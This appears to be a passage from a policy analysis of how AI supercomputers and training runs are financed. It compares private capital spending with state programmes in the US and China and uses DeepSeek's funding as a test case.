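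Electricity is likely to matter more in future. If the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on growth, ahead of money and chip production. Governments decide on permits and grid connections, and in China state companies own the grid. China plans to invest over 5 trillion yuan in its grids in 2026–2030, more than the forecast investment in computing. That could become an advantage if American companies have more chips than they can power. For now, electricity is a small part of the cost of training, and cheap power in western China has not made up for weaker chips.

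State-backed loans have the worst record. They helped Chinese cities build computing centres, many of which then stood idle. Japan's subsidies, though smaller in scale, worked better because companies had to put in at least half the money and find customers.

### Runs too expensive for companies

In his 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones described when states might need to fund AI training. He thought companies could soon afford models with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at up to about $1 billion each. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost of a model towards $1 trillion, which he thought markets of the time could not finance. At that point, either AI would have created far richer companies or states could take over the funding. The Apollo programme took a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion today, so public spending on that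 scale was possible in principle.

The first part of the argument has held up well, although Jones expected projects a hundred times larger within months, and they took years. At 4.2-fold growth a year, training compute increases a thousandfold in just under five years, by early 2025. By then, Colossus running for 90 days at 30% utilisation could deliver about 1,500 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Private money paid for all of this growth.

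Companies' budgets have also grown faster than the essay assumed. It put the yearly capital spending of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $20 billion each, and the three now plan to spend about ten times as much. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building and power equipment. The 2026 budgets of the four largest American spenders could more than cover two such machines.

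If hardware costs kept growing 1.9-fold a year, the first $1 trillion machine would arrive in about 2032 or 2033. A $1 trillion training run would come later, because one run uses up only part of a machine's value. The argument could therefore still prove right eventually. The limit would also come sooner if AI revenue collapsed, since companies can spend at this rate only while investors expect a return.

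In November 2024, while companies could still fund their own training runs, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated what such a project could do with the share of the US economy that Apollo received at its peak, about $244 billion a year. It could carry out a training run of roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP by late 2027, which is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

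That would be about eight times what the 4.2-fold trend gives for the same date. Yet $244 billion is only a third of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The state would contribute mainly by concentrating chips in one effort, since companies divide theirs among competing models, cloud customers and everyday services. A government with emergency powers might do this without paying for most of the hardware, but it would have to take computing power from paying users and win over engineers who now work for rival firms.

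Congress has provided nothing on that scale. The Energy Department has announced just over $320 million in investments for the Genesis Mission, about 1/700 of Epoch AI's yearly figure, although President Trump's order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project.

### Spending claims and rivalry

American officials used claims about Chinese spending to argue for more American spending. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that China was investing more in AI than the United States, and two years later it asked for $32 billion a year. Commentators used the $70 billion figure in a similar way, and Bloomberg compared China's $1.4 trillion for "new infrastructure" with the $52 billion proposed for American chips. In each case, either the Chinese figure covered much more than the American one or nobody knew what it covered.

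It is much less clear that these comparisons increased government spending. Congress did not provide the $32 billion or anything close to it. It did provide $52.7 billion for chips, but the pandemic chip shortage and dependence on Taiwan were good reasons to do so regardless of any estimate of Chinese funding. The commission also had other arguments, such as the loss of university scientists to companies. Inflated figures probably made it easier to describe AI as a race with China and may have made some legislators more receptive, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

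The largest increase in spending came from companies, which were mostly competing with one another for customers. The Chinese event that most alarmed American investors was DeepSeek's release of a strong model that had been cheap to train. Nvidia then lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single day in January 2025.

Trivium China has made the reverse comparison, using the American companies' capital spending to argue that China "will need to spend a lot more". That total includes Amazon's warehouses, so it could mislead Chinese readers in the same way that Chinese totals that included railways once misled American readers.

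### DeepSeek as a test

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones but led among models that anyone can download. That is a good result for a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. State funding for training explains little of this success, at least for DeepSeek.

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the company's breakthrough, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the Abu Dhabi government had used to train Falcon-180B more than a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3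 was a far better model because DeepSeek's methods were better.

The state invested later and, at first, only a small sum. DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the Big Fund, China's state chip fund, had been expected to lead the round, but Liang Wenfeng personally put in about 20 billion yuan and became the largest backer. The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026). That was about 2% of the money raised and about 0.25% of the company at its valuation of 400 billion yuan.

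The terms mattered more than the amount. The national AI fund got voting rights and could sell its shares at any time, while other outside investors got no votes and had to keep their shares for five years. The fund has too few shares to outvote the founder, so the arrangement looks more like a way to give the government a say in an important company than a way to finance its training runs.

State-owned companies played a bigger part in the second round that autumn. Yicai Global reports that China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each contributed about 7.7% of the money. If the round raised the reported 105.5 billion yuan, each invested about 8 billion. With the national AI fund's share, that makes at least 11% of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026. China Telecom also invested an undisclosed amount. Very little of this money came from government budgets,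 and all of it came too late to pay for the models that made DeepSeek famous.

DeepSeek did benefit from the state less directly. For example, many of its researchers came from public universities. Other Chinese developers took state money earlier. Shanghai's funds invested in MiniMax, and several city governments' funds backed Zhipu, which Jiang values at $95 billion. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a Chinese company could reach the front rank without state investment, but not that its rivals would have done as well without it.

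State support may matter more for the next models. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less income to spend on computing. They also need domestic chips, which depend on factories that the Big Fund helped to finance. By August 2026 the delivery company Meituan had trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the technical details of that run. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cluster could do about 290 times GPT-3's training compute in 90 days at 30% utilisation. Meituan is a private company, but it could not have trained the model on Chinese chips without an industry that the state had spent more than a decade building.
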